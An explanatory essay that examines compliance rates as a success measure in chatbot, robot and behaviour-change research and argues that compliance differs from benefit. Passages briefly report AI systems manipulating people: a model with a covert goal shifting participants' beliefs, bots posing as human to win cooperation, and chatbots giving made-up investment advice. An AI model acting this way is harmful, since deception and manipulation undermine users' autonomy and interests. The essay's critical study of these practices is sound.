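# User compliance as a measure of success in human-agent interaction research

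## What does it mean to measure compliance?

In one experiment, a chatbot answers a customer's question about a bank card and then asks the customer to fill in a feedback survey that takes a few minutes. The experimenters vary how the chatbot talks and measure compliance as the share of people who say yes.

A compliance rate is the share of people who do, or agree to do, what an agent asks or recommends. An agent is any system, such as a chatbot, robot or behaviour-change program, that interacts with a person and can make requests or give advice. Researchers who study these interactions often use the compliance rate, or a similar measure, to decide whether a design works. The practice grew out of the social psychology of requests and Stanford research in the 1990s on how people treat computers. Neither tradition required researchers to check whether people benefited from complying.

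### Compliance and the terms around it

Psychologists define compliance narrowly. *Social Influence*, a review of research on compliance and conformity (Cialdini and Goldstein, 2004), defines it as acquiescence to a request. The request can be explicit, as when someone at the door asks for a donation, or implicit, as in a political advertisement that praises a candidate without asking for a vote. Either way, the person recognises that someone is urging a particular response. A user who leaves a pre-ticked box alone without noticing it has therefore not complied in this sense, though the server log may be the same as for a user who has.

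The definition of compliance leaves out the merits of the request. Cialdini and Goldstein describe an experiment in which Davis and Knowles sold holiday cards door to door for three dollars. Sales were higher than with a plain pitch only when the seller first gave the price as three hundred pennies, then restated it as three dollars and called it a bargain. The number of people who bought the cards changed even though the offer was the same in every version.

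An outcome variable is the quantity researchers use to decide whether a design worked, and the same design can succeed on one outcome variable and fail on another. Andrew, Borriello and Fogarty's *Toward a Systematic Understanding of Suggestion Tactics in Persuasive Technologies* describes a 30-day trial by Bickmore and colleagues of an animated exercise coach. Giving the coach social and emotional skills made no significant difference to how much people exercised, but it did make them more eager to continue working with the coach. A proxy is an easily measured quantity that stands in for one that is harder to measure. If the trial had measured only eagerness to continue, as a proxy for exercise, the social skills would have appeared to be a success.

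Compliance also differs from reliance, which means using a system's advice or output in one's own decision. A doctor who consults a diagnostic program and moves halfway towards its answer is relying on it, even if the program made no request. Compliance and reliance overlap when the program recommends a treatment and the doctor prescribes it.

Persuasion is any attempt to change what someone believes or does by communication, so compliance is one possible response to it. Manipulation is persuasion that works by bypassing or impairing the person's reasoning. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, contrast it with rational persuasion, which works through relevant facts and sound reasons. They concede that the two are hard to separate in practice, since a fitness coach may cite the proven health benefits of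 exercise and shame the client's body in the same session. Philosophers also dispute how to distinguish them in theory. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) observes that peer pressure does not seem to bypass reason, while ordinary trust in what others tell us does. Critics usually object that manipulation damages autonomy, a person's ability to decide and act on reasons and values that are their own. A compliance rate does not show whether the agent gained compliance through manipulation or rational persuasion.

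That leaves benefit, which is how much better or worse off the person is for having complied. It has to be judged by something other than compliance, such as money, health, or the person's own opinion of the choice a year later. If complying counted as proof that the choice was right, no experiment could find a design that succeeded in getting people to comply but harmed them.

Benefit in this sense means benefit to the person who complies, which makes charity an awkward case. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) compares donation appeals by language models with appeals by people, using the amount that 658 participants donated from a fixed bonus. The models' appeals raised more, by a very small margin. The extra money came from the donors and went to someone else, so judging whether the more effective appeal was the better design requires a view about the cause and about what the donors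 would later think of their gifts.

How an agent gets someone to comply is a separate question from what the compliance leads to. An honest argument can lead to harm. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of someone who is persuaded by good reasons to feed a child a nutritious meal, with no way of knowing that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) distinguish process harm from outcome harm. Process harm is the wrong done by subverting someone's reasoning, whatever happens next. Outcome harm occurs only if the person's beliefs or behaviour change against their interest.

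The same team at Google DeepMind estimated outcome harm by proxy, measuring how far participants' beliefs and behaviour shifted after talking to a model with a covert goal, compared with people who read information cards. A study of a health coach or a sales assistant could record the same kind of shift and report it as success. The size of the shift does not show whether it was good for the participants, so someone has to judge that separately.

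### Why anyone expected people to say yes to a machine

In the early 1990s, Clifford Nass and colleagues at Stanford proposed that people would do a computer a favour. Their slogan was "computers are social actors" (CASA), meaning that the rules that govern dealings between people also apply to dealings with computers (Nass et al., 1996). They claimed that people react this way automatically, and are polite to a machine even when they know it has no feelings. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, summarises the evolutionary argument for this claim: for nearly all of human history only living creatures, mostly other humans, behaved socially, so the brain evolved fast responses to social cues and has had no time to evolve an exception for machines.

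The best-known test concerned politeness. A computer tutored participants, tested them, and praised its own teaching. Participants then rated its performance, either on the same computer or on an identical one in another room. With ten people in each group, ratings averaged 5.6 out of 10 on the computer that had taught them and 4.5 on the other. People similarly give kinder ratings when the person they are rating is the one who asks.

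Politeness is not the same as compliance. *How Users Reciprocate to Computers* (Fogg and Nass, 1997) measured behaviour directly, using 76 participants to test the rule that people should help those who help them. A computer first ran what looked like a web search for each participant and returned either very useful or mediocre information. A computer then asked the participant to compare colours on the screen, supposedly to build a palette that matched human perception. Participants could make as many or as few comparisons as they liked. Among those who had received good help, participants who worked with the same computer made 11.0 comparisons on average, while those who had moved to a different but identical computer made 5.9. The first group also made fewer mistakes and reported feeling happier.

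The paper opens with patients who need to follow a doctor's regimen and people who could manage their money more wisely, but it measured extra work on a colour chart that was only a pretext. Connecting the two requires assuming that a technique that gets people to do favours for a machine will also serve their own ends, which Fogg and Nass did not claim to have shown. They left the question of when such persuasion is beneficial and ethical to further research and debate.

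A later replication has weakened support for the underlying theory. Heyselaar repeated the politeness experiment with 132 participants, following the original scripts, and the two groups gave the computer the same average rating, 5.7. She suggests that people react socially to machines only while the machines are new to them. Another possible explanation is that participants used to cloud services may have assumed that the second computer would pass on what they typed, and so been polite to both. The replication also tested only politeness, not favours.

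Chatbots built on language models are newer and far more fluent than a 1990s tutor program, but Petrasch and Jucks (2026), in *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs*, expect the old finding to hold for them. In their experiment, 327 participants watched scenes such as a student sarcastically thanking a chatbot for sending her to a cafeteria that turned out to be closed. Participants tended to think the chatbot would recognize the sarcasm, although it had no way of knowing the cafeteria was closed. That looks like a habit carried over from human conversation. It is weaker evidence about whether people will do what a chatbot asks. Petrasch and Jucks also cite work in which seeing a model as intelligent raised people's reliance on its advice, while seeing it as having emotions lowered it. If Heyselaar is right about novelty, a compliance rate from one generation of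 machines may not carry over to the next.

### How influence became a field, and compliance its yardstick

BJ Fogg, a doctoral student of Nass's, turned these experiments into a discipline. In *Captology* (Fogg, 1997), he gave that name to the study of computers as persuasive technologies. He founded Stanford's Persuasive Technology Lab the following year, according to *Stanford*, his page about his career there.

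*Persuasive Computers* (Fogg, 1998) set out the field's terms, defining persuasion as an attempt to shape, reinforce or change behaviours, feelings or thoughts. Fogg argued that because machines have no intentions, a computer counts as persuasive only through the intent of its designer, of someone who gives it to another person, or of a user who adopts it to change their own habits. Whose intent it is matters a good deal for whether the user benefits, since someone who buys a calorie counter to eat less has at least chosen the goal. Fogg nonetheless advised the young field to concentrate on technologies whose designers intended them to persuade.

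He also recommended behaviour change as "the test and metric for persuasive computers". His definition included thoughts and feelings, but he considered that too broad to guide early research. He gave three reasons for choosing behaviour: it is thought to be harder to change than attitudes, it matters more to people who care about real-world outcomes, and researchers can observe it without relying on participants' self-reports.

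These are sensible reasons for preferring behaviour to attitudes, but they don't show that the changed behaviour is good for anyone. Fogg knew this, and asked researchers to assess unintended side-effects as well as intended impact. The same paper has a table of who gains and who loses from various persuasive systems. One entry is a slot machine whose animation and narration make gambling more compelling. Judged by behaviour change, the machine is very successful, even though the players lose money and time while the manufacturer and the casino gain.

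Later critics thought the field still used the metric but neglected the table. In Pacific Standard's *The Invisible, Manipulative Power of Persuasive Technology*, Bran Knowles, a researcher at Lancaster University, objected that users are expected to accept the designer's chosen behaviour as correct, while nobody expects the designer to justify it. Her own project was an app that encouraged people to shop locally, and she acknowledged that the economic case for this was unproven.

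Measuring compliance spares researchers from having to make that argument, which is much of the work it saves. The other advantages are practical. Each participant either complies or doesn't, so researchers can compare two designs by comparing two percentages. The answer arrives within minutes, whereas the benefit of a savings plan or a course of exercise may take years to appear. Compliance is also behaviour, or close to it (agreeing to fill in a survey is not yet filling one in). Software can log it with almost no effort, which is also why product teams collect such data and why developers can use it as a reward, the number that training adjusts a model to increase. Benefit is harder to measure because it requires an agreed standard, a long wait, and some estimate of how the same people would have fared had they refused.

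### When the two measures disagree

A hypothetical example shows how much compliance and benefit can differ. A chatbot recommends a course of action to 1,000 users. Complying would benefit 400 of them by 10 points each and harm the other 600 by 5 points each. Declining has no effect. In Design A, the chatbot explains the choice, including whom it suits. In Design B, it pressures users, for example by making them feel guilty for hesitating, a tactic that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) includes among its opening examples.

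| | Design A (explains) | Design B (pressures) |
|---|---|---|
| Compliers among the 400 who would gain 10 | 300 | 360 |
| Compliers among the 600 who would lose 5 | 60 | 420 |
| Compliance rate | 36% | 78% |
| Total benefit | 3,000 − 300 = 2,700 | 3,600 − 2,100 = 1,500 |

Design B more than doubles the compliance of the other design but delivers only a little over half the benefit. A study with compliance as its outcome variable would correctly find that B is more persuasive, and would recommend it.

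B's lower total comes entirely from the 420 extra people who comply under it. Sixty of them gain 10 points each and 360 lose 5 each, a net loss of 1,200. So compliance ranks the two designs correctly only if the extra people who comply under the second design gain more in total than they lose. With these payoffs, the advice would have to suit more than a third of them, but it suits only one in seven. If all 1,000 users had stood to gain 10 points, B would have had both higher compliance and a higher total, 7,800 to 3,600.

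Better targeting could not have brought B's total up to A's. At 78% compliance, even a chatbot that persuaded all 400 people who gain would also have to persuade 380 who lose, for a total of 2,100 points, which is still less than A's. The best possible design here has a compliance rate of 40%, all of it from people who gain, and yields 4,000 points. At 100% compliance, the total falls to 1,000. These totals leave out any harm from the pressure itself, so anyone who counts process harm should mark B down further.

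In a real study, nobody can identify the 420, because each user meets only one version of the chatbot and nobody sees how they would have responded to the other. Researchers can still compare the versions without knowing who those users are. They can assign users to A or B at random, wait, and then measure how everyone is doing, including the people who refused. In the invented case, the averages would be about 2.7 points per user for A and 1.5 for B.

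## How do robot and chatbot studies count compliance?

The chatbot that answers a question about a bank card and then asks for feedback comes from an experiment published in 2020, before large language models were common in customer service. The experiment's measure of compliance is about as simple as possible, and the experimenters describe their procedure in enough detail for readers to check what the number means.

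### A favour for a chatbot

The experimenters recruited German participants through Facebook groups and gave them the single task of asking a bank's chatbot whether their debit card would work in the United States. IBM's Watson Assistant interpreted their messages and selected the replies. The experimenters varied two features of the conversation independently, which gave four versions (a 2×2 design), and randomly assigned each participant to one.

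One feature was how human the chatbot seemed. In the human-like versions, it introduced itself as Alex, used the word "I", asked how the user was and whether they had used a chatbot before, and adapted its next line to the answers. The other feature was a small request, for a rating of one to five stars, which the chatbot made before its main request in half of the versions. In every version, the main request was for the user to fill in a questionnaire that takes five to seven minutes.

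Psychologists call this use of a small request the foot-in-the-door technique. Freedman and Fraser demonstrated it in 1966 by phoning housewives to ask a few questions about household products. Three days later, they asked to send researchers to search the women's cupboards for two hours. Women who had taken the first call were twice as likely to agree as women who heard only the large request. The usual explanation is that people take their first yes as a sign that they approve of the cause, and then want to act consistently.

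Both features seemed to work for the chatbot. These are the shares of users who said yes to the questionnaire:

| | No small request | Small request first |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 63% | 77% |
| Human-like chatbot | 84% | 95% |

The experimenters summarise the effects as odds ratios, 2.5 for the small request and 4.0 for the human-like cues, after adjusting for age, gender and several attitudes. Odds are the number of people who say yes for each person who says no. At 63% compliance there are 1.7 yeses for each no, and at 84% a little over 5, so the odds can triple while the share of people who comply rises by only a third. The experimenters' statement that users of the human-like chatbot were almost four times as likely to comply is true only of the odds.

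The researchers counted a click on "Yes" as compliance. The conversation ended whichever answer the user gave, and everyone went on to the researchers' own questionnaire about the experience, so nobody had the chance to keep or break the promise. The researchers acknowledge this, and list whether users "actually fulfil the agreed large commitment" among the questions for later work.

The user also stood to gain, at most, the satisfaction of helping. The chatbot had already answered the question about the card before it made the request, and a real survey would have taken the user several minutes. The experimenters care about the request because customers' ratings of a service help a firm predict which customers will stay. That is a respectable reason, but it concerns the firm's interests rather than the user's. They also suggest trying the same techniques on requests to sign up for a service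 or buy a product, where a user who agrees could lose much more than seven minutes.

The chatbot with human-like cues also made a different request. Alex asked for feedback to help it improve, whereas the plain chatbot asked for feedback to improve the interaction in general, so some of the effect may come from turning a survey into a personal favour. The experimenters attribute the effect to social presence, the feeling of human contact in a conversation, and their statistical analysis supports this. But participants rated social presence after they had responded to the request. Someone who has just agreed to help Alex might well rate Alex as warmer, by the same reasoning about self-consistency that explains the foot-in-the-door effect.

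Later work gives less reason to expect large effects from human-like cues. *Persuasive agents* (Ischen, 2022), a doctoral thesis at the University of Amsterdam, compared chatbots with different levels of these cues, and also compared chatbots with interactive websites. People mostly followed recommendations to a similar extent and were equally comfortable disclosing personal information. They even saw a chatbot without special cues as less human than a website. Ischen also found an indirect effect, in which cues made a chatbot seem more human and people who saw it that way followed its recommendations more. This indirect effect fits the bank experiment's explanation of why cues work, but the thesis gives little support for an effect as large as the one in that experiment.

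### Who is in the denominator

A compliance rate depends as much on who is counted as on how many comply. Of the 308 people who started the bank experiment, 32 didn't finish. The experimenters removed another 97 who failed at least one of two checks: whether they remembered the chatbot giving its name or asking how they were, and whether they remembered it asking for feedback twice. They then removed 22 of the remaining 179 for refusing to give a star rating, and four for finding the experiment unrealistic. The published rates describe the 153 people left, about half of those who began.

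The exclusion of the 22 users who refused the small request matters most. Random assignment makes two groups comparable at the start, but they stay comparable only if the experimenters treat both alike afterwards. Only users in the small-request versions could refuse a small request, so only those versions lost their least cooperative users. Equally uncooperative users in the other versions stayed in the data and presumably clicked "No" to the questionnaire.

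The experimenters report percentages without group sizes, so a recount has to assume the sizes. If the 179 people were split evenly, about 89 were in the small-request versions. Removing the 22 leaves 67, of whom about 58 said yes, based on the average of the two published rates. Counting the 22 as refusals instead gives about 58 of 89. This ignores the four sceptics, who barely affect the result.

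| | Small request first | No small request |
|---|---|---|
| 22 refusers removed | 86% | 74% |
| 22 refusers counted as saying no | about 65% | 74% |

The small-request versions go from a lead of 12 points to a deficit of about 9. This result depends little on the assumption of an even split, because the two rates would tie only if roughly 129 of the 153 people in the final data had been in the small-request versions, which random assignment would essentially never produce. It depends more on the assumption that all 22 people who refused to click on a star would also have refused the questionnaire. If about eight of them would have agreed to it, the rates would be level.

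The recount removes the evidence that the small request helped, but it doesn't show that the request backfired, because chance could produce a 9-point deficit in groups this small. The experimenters made the exclusion because the theory concerns people who have already said yes once, and earlier foot-in-the-door research had done the same. But a fair test would compare those people with people in the other group who would also have said yes once, and nobody can identify them. Besides, a bank that installed the chatbot would make the small request to everybody.

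The recount leaves the result for human-like cues mostly unchanged, because half of the users of each kind of chatbot received the small request. The 97 people who failed the checks could be a problem for both results. People who don't notice a chatbot's name may be paying little attention, and may therefore be less inclined to do it a favour.

Real users can also leave before the survey request appears, an option the experiment left out. The experimenters point out that many people close the chat window once they have their answer. Because the compliance rate counts only people who reached the request and answered it, a chatbot whose small talk drove away half its users could still have a 95% compliance rate among those who stayed.

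### A robot asks for two years

Removing people can also distort a result in the opposite direction. Büttner, Gutzmann and colleagues (2023), in *Would You Help Me Voluntarily for the Next Two Years?*, tested the door-in-the-face technique, which follows a request so large that people refuse it with a smaller one. The smaller request looks like a concession, and people tend to return concessions. In Cialdini's experiments of the 1970s, between 45% and 54% of those who had refused the large request agreed to the small one, compared with 17% to 33% of people who heard only the small one.

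Büttner and colleagues placed a humanoid robot in a pedestrian zone in the German town of Goslar and invited passers-by to talk to it. The robot followed a fixed script. It asked 53 people to spend two hours a week for two years helping international students get to know German culture. If they refused, it asked them to help at a single two-hour event. Another 49 people heard only the second request.

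To the researchers' surprise, 13 of the 53 agreed to the two years. Nine more agreed to the single event, and 31 turned down both. In the other group, 25 of the 49 agreed to the event.

Büttner and colleagues calculate compliance in two ways. When they count everyone, 41.5% of the door-in-the-face group agreed to one request or the other, against 51% of the comparison group, and the difference could easily be chance. When they exclude people who accepted the large request, as earlier door-in-the-face studies did, 9 of the remaining 40 (22.5%) agreed to the event. The difference from the comparison group is then statistically significant and suggests that the technique backfires badly when a robot uses it. But they explain that this second calculation is biased, because it removes the most willing quarter of the group, and they conclude only that they have no evidence that the technique works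 for robots.

It is also unclear whether the 13 people who accepted the larger request meant to do the work, which came to about 200 unpaid hours at two hours a week for two years. The robot asked people to answer yes if they could see themselves doing it "in principle", with the date to follow, and no one had to sign anything. Some may have agreed out of generosity, while others may have thought that saying yes to a robot in the street committed them to nothing, or wanted to see what it would do next.

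The evidence is more favourable for robots that use the foot-in-the-door technique. Büttner and colleagues cite an experiment by Lee and Liang that found a strong effect, regardless of how credible the robot seemed. The two techniques rely on different motives, so one could work for machines even if the other doesn't. People may want to see themselves as consistent no matter who is asking, but to return a concession they must think the robot has made one.

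### Counting work

Some robot experiments avoid the problem of empty promises by measuring what people do. In *A Matter of Height* (Faber, Grishko and colleagues, 2025), 44 students completed a short computer task and were told the experiment was over. While each student waited for course credit, a wheeled service table rolled in, carrying a tablet with an invitation to answer 300 questions. A researcher who was out of sight steered the table. It was 95 cm tall for half of the students and 132 cm tall for the rest. Students could stop after every 25 questions.

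Whether the robot's height mattered depends on the measure of compliance. Seventeen of 22 students picked up the tablet from the short robot and 15 of 22 from the tall one, a difference that is not statistically significant. Students answered an average of 132.9 questions for the short robot and 80.6 for the tall one. Faber and colleagues treat this second difference as significant, with a p-value of 0.05, but it falls just short of the threshold. Their test statistic is 4.00, and the usual cut-off for a sample of this size is 4.08. The result is interesting because people usually comply more with taller people, but it needs to be replicated.

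Answering 130 questions is a better sign of compliance than clicking "Yes" once, but it isn't a better sign that the person benefited. One student stopped to study for an exam, which sounds like a sensible decision but lowers the compliance score. The researchers suggest that making a robot more appealing and less uncomfortable to be near may be enough to raise compliance significantly, but a more appealing robot might have left this student with less time to study.

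*Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* measures compliance from the point when a participant asks to stop. In its two experiments, participants practised a visual search task with a coach, which was either a person or one of several robots, including a modified Roomba vacuum cleaner. When a participant asked to stop, the coach repeatedly urged them to keep practising. Participants went on for up to 11 minutes at a robot's request, though they complied less with robots than with a human coach. How human the robot looked made little difference.

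These experiments counted each extra minute of practice as compliance, after participants had already said they wanted to stop. Good coaches also push people past the point where they would like to give up, but the feedback on performance here was deliberately ambiguous, so participants had little means of judging whether more practice was helping.

*The persuasive power of robot touch* describes an experiment in which people counted as more compliant if they expressed more interest in a course that a robot suggested. People expressed more interest when the robot touched their hand while making the suggestion. Expressing interest requires almost nothing of a person, and the robot's touch has no bearing on whether the course would suit them.

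### Robots that choose their own arguments

Since about 2023, researchers have been connecting robots to language models, which lets a robot answer objections instead of following a script. In *Exploring persuasive Interactions with generative social Robots*, Vonschallen, Finsler and colleagues (2025) connected the humanoid robot Pepper to a version of GPT-4 for a pilot study with 12 participants. Each participant divided 100 Swiss francs among three fictional charities, then 20 school lessons among five subjects, then 400 grams of food among five kinds of ingredient. After each choice, the robot tried to persuade the participant to change it, and the participant could question the robot before choosing again.

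Participants moved in the direction the robot recommended in 22 of 36 attempts (61%). They did so most often for food (9 of 12) and least often for charities (6 of 12). On average, the share going to the option the robot favoured rose by 32%. Participants' general attitudes to the topics didn't appear to change.

The researchers had instructed the robot to argue for whichever option the participant had given the least, regardless of its merits. That could be excellent advice for someone who had left out vegetables, but it also meant arguing against the judgment of someone who had thought hard about the charities and ranked one last. The rule is a reasonable way to create disagreement in a laboratory, but compliance would count as a success in both cases.

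The study also had no comparison group that chose twice without hearing from the robot. People often adjust a first attempt when they get a second look, so some of the 22 changes might have happened anyway. One participant went along with all three of the robot's suggestions but said afterwards that it was not persuasive at all. Either the robot influenced her more than she noticed or she had her own reasons for changing. With 12 participants, Vonschallen and colleagues draw no statistical conclusions and present the study mainly as a test of the method.

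*Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans* (Vonschallen, Schmiedel and Eyssel, 2026) summarises a larger experiment that used the same method. In it, 113 people discussed fitness, nutrition and investment choices with a GPT-4 chatbot, and the researchers measured success by how far people shifted resources towards the chatbot's recommendation. The chatbot was more persuasive when the researchers gave it information about the user or detailed information about the options.

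Here the researchers did check the quality of the advice, by reading the conversations. Chatbots without the detailed information sometimes made recommendations that were inaccurate or made up. The main measure doesn't capture this, though it matters in an investment adviser. In this experiment the better-informed chatbot was also more persuasive, so compliance happened to rise with quality. The paper's stated aim is to build agents that "motivate rather than manipulate", and an experiment could test for that by scoring people's final meals or portfolios against an independent standard as well as against the chatbot's advice.

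### Games with a payoff

In economists' games, the points or money each player ends up with provide such a standard. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Both do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each does better still by defecting while the other cooperates. Cooperating is a little different from complying with a request, but researchers use the cooperation rate in much the same way, as a sign of how well a machine interacts with people.

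Büttner and colleagues describe experiments in which Sandoval and colleagues had people play such games with a robot and with a human. People cooperated more readily with the human, but returned good and bad treatment about equally with both. In a separate experiment, a robot playing rock-paper-scissors asked for a small favour, and in one version offered extra money for it. When the robot later asked for help with another task, people it had offered the bribe helped less. Sandoval and colleagues thought some participants might have mistaken the offer for a malfunction.

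Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues (2019) had participants play repeated rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with a person or a bot, after telling them, truthfully or falsely, which it was. Bots got more cooperation than people did as long as participants thought the bot was human. This advantage disappeared when participants knew they were playing with a bot, and it did not return even after many rounds with a cooperative one.

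This result is awkward for anyone who judges designs by their outcomes alone. Mutual cooperation pays both players more than mutual defection, so participants who believed the lie may well have earned more than those who knew the truth. The deceptive design looks better when measured by cooperation, or even by money. The objection has to be to the process, which gave people a false belief about whom they were dealing with. The bank chatbot study advises companies to tell customers that they are talking to a machine, on the grounds that human-like manners win compliance without any pretence.

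### What reactance adds

A person may ignore a robot because they didn't hear it or because they resented being told what to do. Boos, Herzog and colleagues (2022), in *A Compliance–Reactance Framework for Evaluating Human-Robot Interaction*, propose a way to tell such cases apart. Reactance is resistance that arises when people feel their freedom to choose is under pressure. It can lead them to do the opposite of what the robot asks, or it can involve anger and hostile thoughts without any change in behaviour.

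Their framework divides a person's response to a robot's cue, such as a beep, a movement or a spoken request, into three steps. The person perceives the cue, understands it as the designer intended, and then acts in line with it or against it. Only people who complete the first two steps can count as compliant or reactant. The person must also have been free to refuse and, much as in Cialdini and Goldstein's definition, must have consciously decided to comply.

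Boos and colleagues also insist on a baseline. They borrow a definition from research on a clinical reminder system, which says that people comply when

P(A | N and S) > P(A | N and no S).

Here A means that a person takes an action, N means that the action is necessary, and S means that the warning system is in use. In words, people take a necessary action more often with the warning system than without it. If they take it less often, this is defined as reactance.

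Suppose a delivery robot beeps at 100 pedestrians to ask them to step aside, and 50 do. The compliance rate is 50%. Interviews then suggest that only 60 people heard and understood the beep, and that 45 of them (75%) stepped aside. On another day the robot stays silent, and 30 in 100 people step aside anyway. The designers need this additional data to conclude that the beep moves about 20 extra people in 100, and that a clearer beep would probably achieve more than a more insistent one.

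The framework would have helped with several of the experiments above. The experiment in which a robot argued about charities and school lessons lacked a baseline. In Goslar, fewer passers-by agreed after the large request than without it, so the biased calculation would have classed them as reactant, although nobody had measured whether they were annoyed. The data can't show whether the 22 people who refused to give the bank's chatbot a star rating were irritated or merely busy. Boos and colleagues accept that behaviour alone will not settle such questions, and recommend interviewing at least a sample of people after a field study.

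The framework is of limited help in judging whether compliance is beneficial. The clinical formula includes a term, N, that restricts the count to cases where the action is necessary. When Boos and colleagues restate the test for robots, they leave out necessity and compare how often people follow a cue with how often they do the same thing without it. A robot could therefore pass the test by persuading people to do something useless. Accordingly, Boos and colleagues advise designers to maximise the probability of compliance while avoiding reactance.

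Boos and colleagues argue that people cooperate when they expect something in return, for themselves or for others, so robots that offer nothing will eventually lose people's cooperation. On this view, a high compliance rate shows that a robot has earned a place in society (they also treat compliance as a form of trust). The argument is plausible for a robot that people meet every day on the same pavement. It is weak for single encounters, where people have no time to learn what complying leads to, and most of the experiments here are single encounters. Boos and colleagues themselves cite an experiment by Ghazali and colleagues in which neither compliance nor reactance predicted whether people intended to use a persuasive robot again. Its participants chose between charities they had no reason to rank, and may have followed the robot because the choice made no difference to them.

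### When the designers want to be followed

People have good reason to grant some requests. Stepping aside for a delivery robot takes a second and lets someone's parcel through. A short survey may improve a service the customer will use again. In such cases, the people asked might well agree that more compliance is better, and a researcher who measures it isn't neglecting their interests.

Evacuation is the clearest case, because everyone wants to get out and there is no time for discussion. *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies* (2020) considers robots that guide part of a crowd to a different exit, which makes a deadly crush at the main one less likely if people follow. Faber and colleagues mention an experiment by Moshkina in which people responded to an evacuation request earlier and faster when the robot acted nervous and afraid. In a real fire, that could save lives,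 even though the robot influences people through their emotions.

In the best-known evacuation experiment, *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette et al., 2016), each participant first followed a robot to a room in a non-emergency task. The robot guided half of them well and made obvious mistakes with the other half. The experimenters then set off a fire alarm and filled the corridor with artificial smoke, and the robot pointed out an escape route. All 26 participants followed the robot, including those who had seen it make mistakes minutes before.

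The compliance rate was therefore 100% for both the reliable robot and the faulty one, even though the two could have led people to very different places in a real fire. The experimenters had wanted to learn whether people would trust a rescue robot enough. Alan Wagner, one of the experimenters, said afterwards that a more important question might be how to stop people from trusting such robots too much.

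Designers can deal with part of this by testing whether the robot finds a safe route before an emergency. Once they know it does, it makes sense to measure how many people follow it. Even then, the highest number may not be the best. A robot that opens up a second exit is meant to divide the crowd, and if everybody followed it, the crush would form at the second exit instead.

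## How do behaviour-change studies define success?

People need to follow an evacuation robot only once, but to benefit from software for exercise, diet, medication or saving electricity, they usually have to follow its advice for months. The software records much of what they do in that time, so researchers can count the steps they take, the doses they log, the days they open the app or the weekly goals they meet. Some of these counts measure whether people use the software and others measure whether they perform the target behaviour (the one its designers want to encourage), but none measure whether their health or lives improve.

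| | Use of the software | Target behaviour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise | Days with the app open | Steps taken | Fitness, blood pressure |
| Diet | Meals logged | Food eaten | Weight, blood sugar |
| Medication | Doses logged | Doses swallowed | Symptoms, survival |
| Energy | Checks of a home display | Electricity used | Bills, comfort at home |

A program can succeed on one measure and fail on another. Someone can open a walking app every day without walking more, or walk 10,000 steps a day and still have high blood pressure. Logged doses are easy to misread because they record use of the app, and someone can tap "taken" without taking the tablet.

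The share of goals met has a different weakness because it depends on who sets the goals. Zhou, Fukuoka and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Machine Learning–Based Automated Personalized Daily Step Goals*, cite growing evidence that a fixed daily target can discourage people and even reduce their activity. They tested software that adapts the target to each person. Adaptive targets may well work better, but lowering people's goals will also raise the share they meet, even if nobody walks any further.

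Research on persuasive technology often groups different kinds of outcome together. In *Internet of things–Enabled technologies as an intervention for childhood obesity*, a review of connected devices, seven studies measured usability and engagement, nine measured what users thought of the technology, eight measured behaviour such as physical activity, and seven measured changes in body mass index. *A panoramic view of personalization based on individual differences* reports that 57% of papers on personalised persuasive systems aimed to change behaviour, 25% to increase motivation and 13% to increase engagement. A good result in any of these papers could be counted as evidence that persuasive technology works.

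Tests of health effects are less common. *Key Components in eHealth Interventions Combining Self-Tracking and Persuasive eCoaching* found 27 such programs, and researchers had tested 17 of them for effects on health. Some recent work separates the measures. *Evaluating the influence of persuasive systems design* (2026) treats users' intention to continue, perceived effectiveness, and weight loss as three outcomes.

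### Behaviour change support systems

Harri Oinas-Kukkonen, who developed one of the field's main frameworks, defined a behaviour change support system in 2013 as an information system designed to form, alter or reinforce attitudes, behaviours or acts of complying, without coercion or deception. A system can form, alter or reinforce each of the three, which gives nine possible outcomes. A reminder to take this evening's tablet targets an act of complying. A program that gets someone to take tablets reliably for a year targets behaviour, and one that convinces them the treatment is worthwhile targets attitude.

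Compliance is therefore a legitimate outcome in this framework, though the least ambitious one. Systems may not use coercion or deception to obtain it. But the nine outcomes do not include the person becoming healthier or better off, so designers have to justify their choice of target in some other way. Under the associated design model, designers should also disclose their intentions and biases, which gives users a chance to judge the target for themselves.

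In *12 years of research into behavior change support systems*, Oinas-Kukkonen, Nabwire and colleagues review 84 papers from a workshop on these systems. They describe a shift from designing the systems towards testing whether they work, but the tests vary widely. In 2024, one team evaluated an app for pregnant women and new mothers by looking at walking, sun exposure and nutrition. Another asked whether people were more inclined to visit a restaurant chain after its Twitter account had replied to them. The restaurant study also fits the definition of behaviour change, although the chain stands to benefit more than the diners.

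### How many studies find an effect

Most of these systems succeed by their own standards. *Trends in Persuasive Technologies for Physical Activity and Sedentary Behavior* (Aldenaini, Alqahtani and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 170 papers and found that 51% reported full success and 29% partial success. Only four papers reported failure, and 14% contained no evaluation. Among the papers with a clear result, about 97% reported at least partial success.

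An older review that looked only at randomised trials found much less favourable results. In *Bringing the laboratory and clinic to the community*, more than half of 21 trials of mobile technology failed to show a significant improvement in health or risk factors. The gap could have several causes, since the two reviews cover different programs, but a randomised trial with a health outcome is a harder test than most of the 170 papers used. Even good trials can leave the role of persuasion unclear. *Persuasive Systems Design Trends in Coronary Heart Disease Management* covers 30 randomised trials, and its reviewers could not determine whether the persuasive features had made the programs more effective.

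Reviewers' categories can also hide harm. Hamari, Koivisto and Pakkanen (2014), in *Do Persuasive Technologies Persuade?*, classified results as fully positive, partially positive, or "negative or no effect". A program that made people less active would fall into the same category as one that changed nothing.

Selective publication is another reason to doubt the success rates, and research on nudges shows how much it can matter. A nudge changes how options appear to people but leaves all of them available at about the same cost, such as making the vegetarian meal the default. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens et al., 2022) combined more than 200 studies and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, which would put the average person who received a nudge ahead of about 67% of those who did not. Mertens and colleagues also found signs of publication bias, which they judged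 to be moderate.

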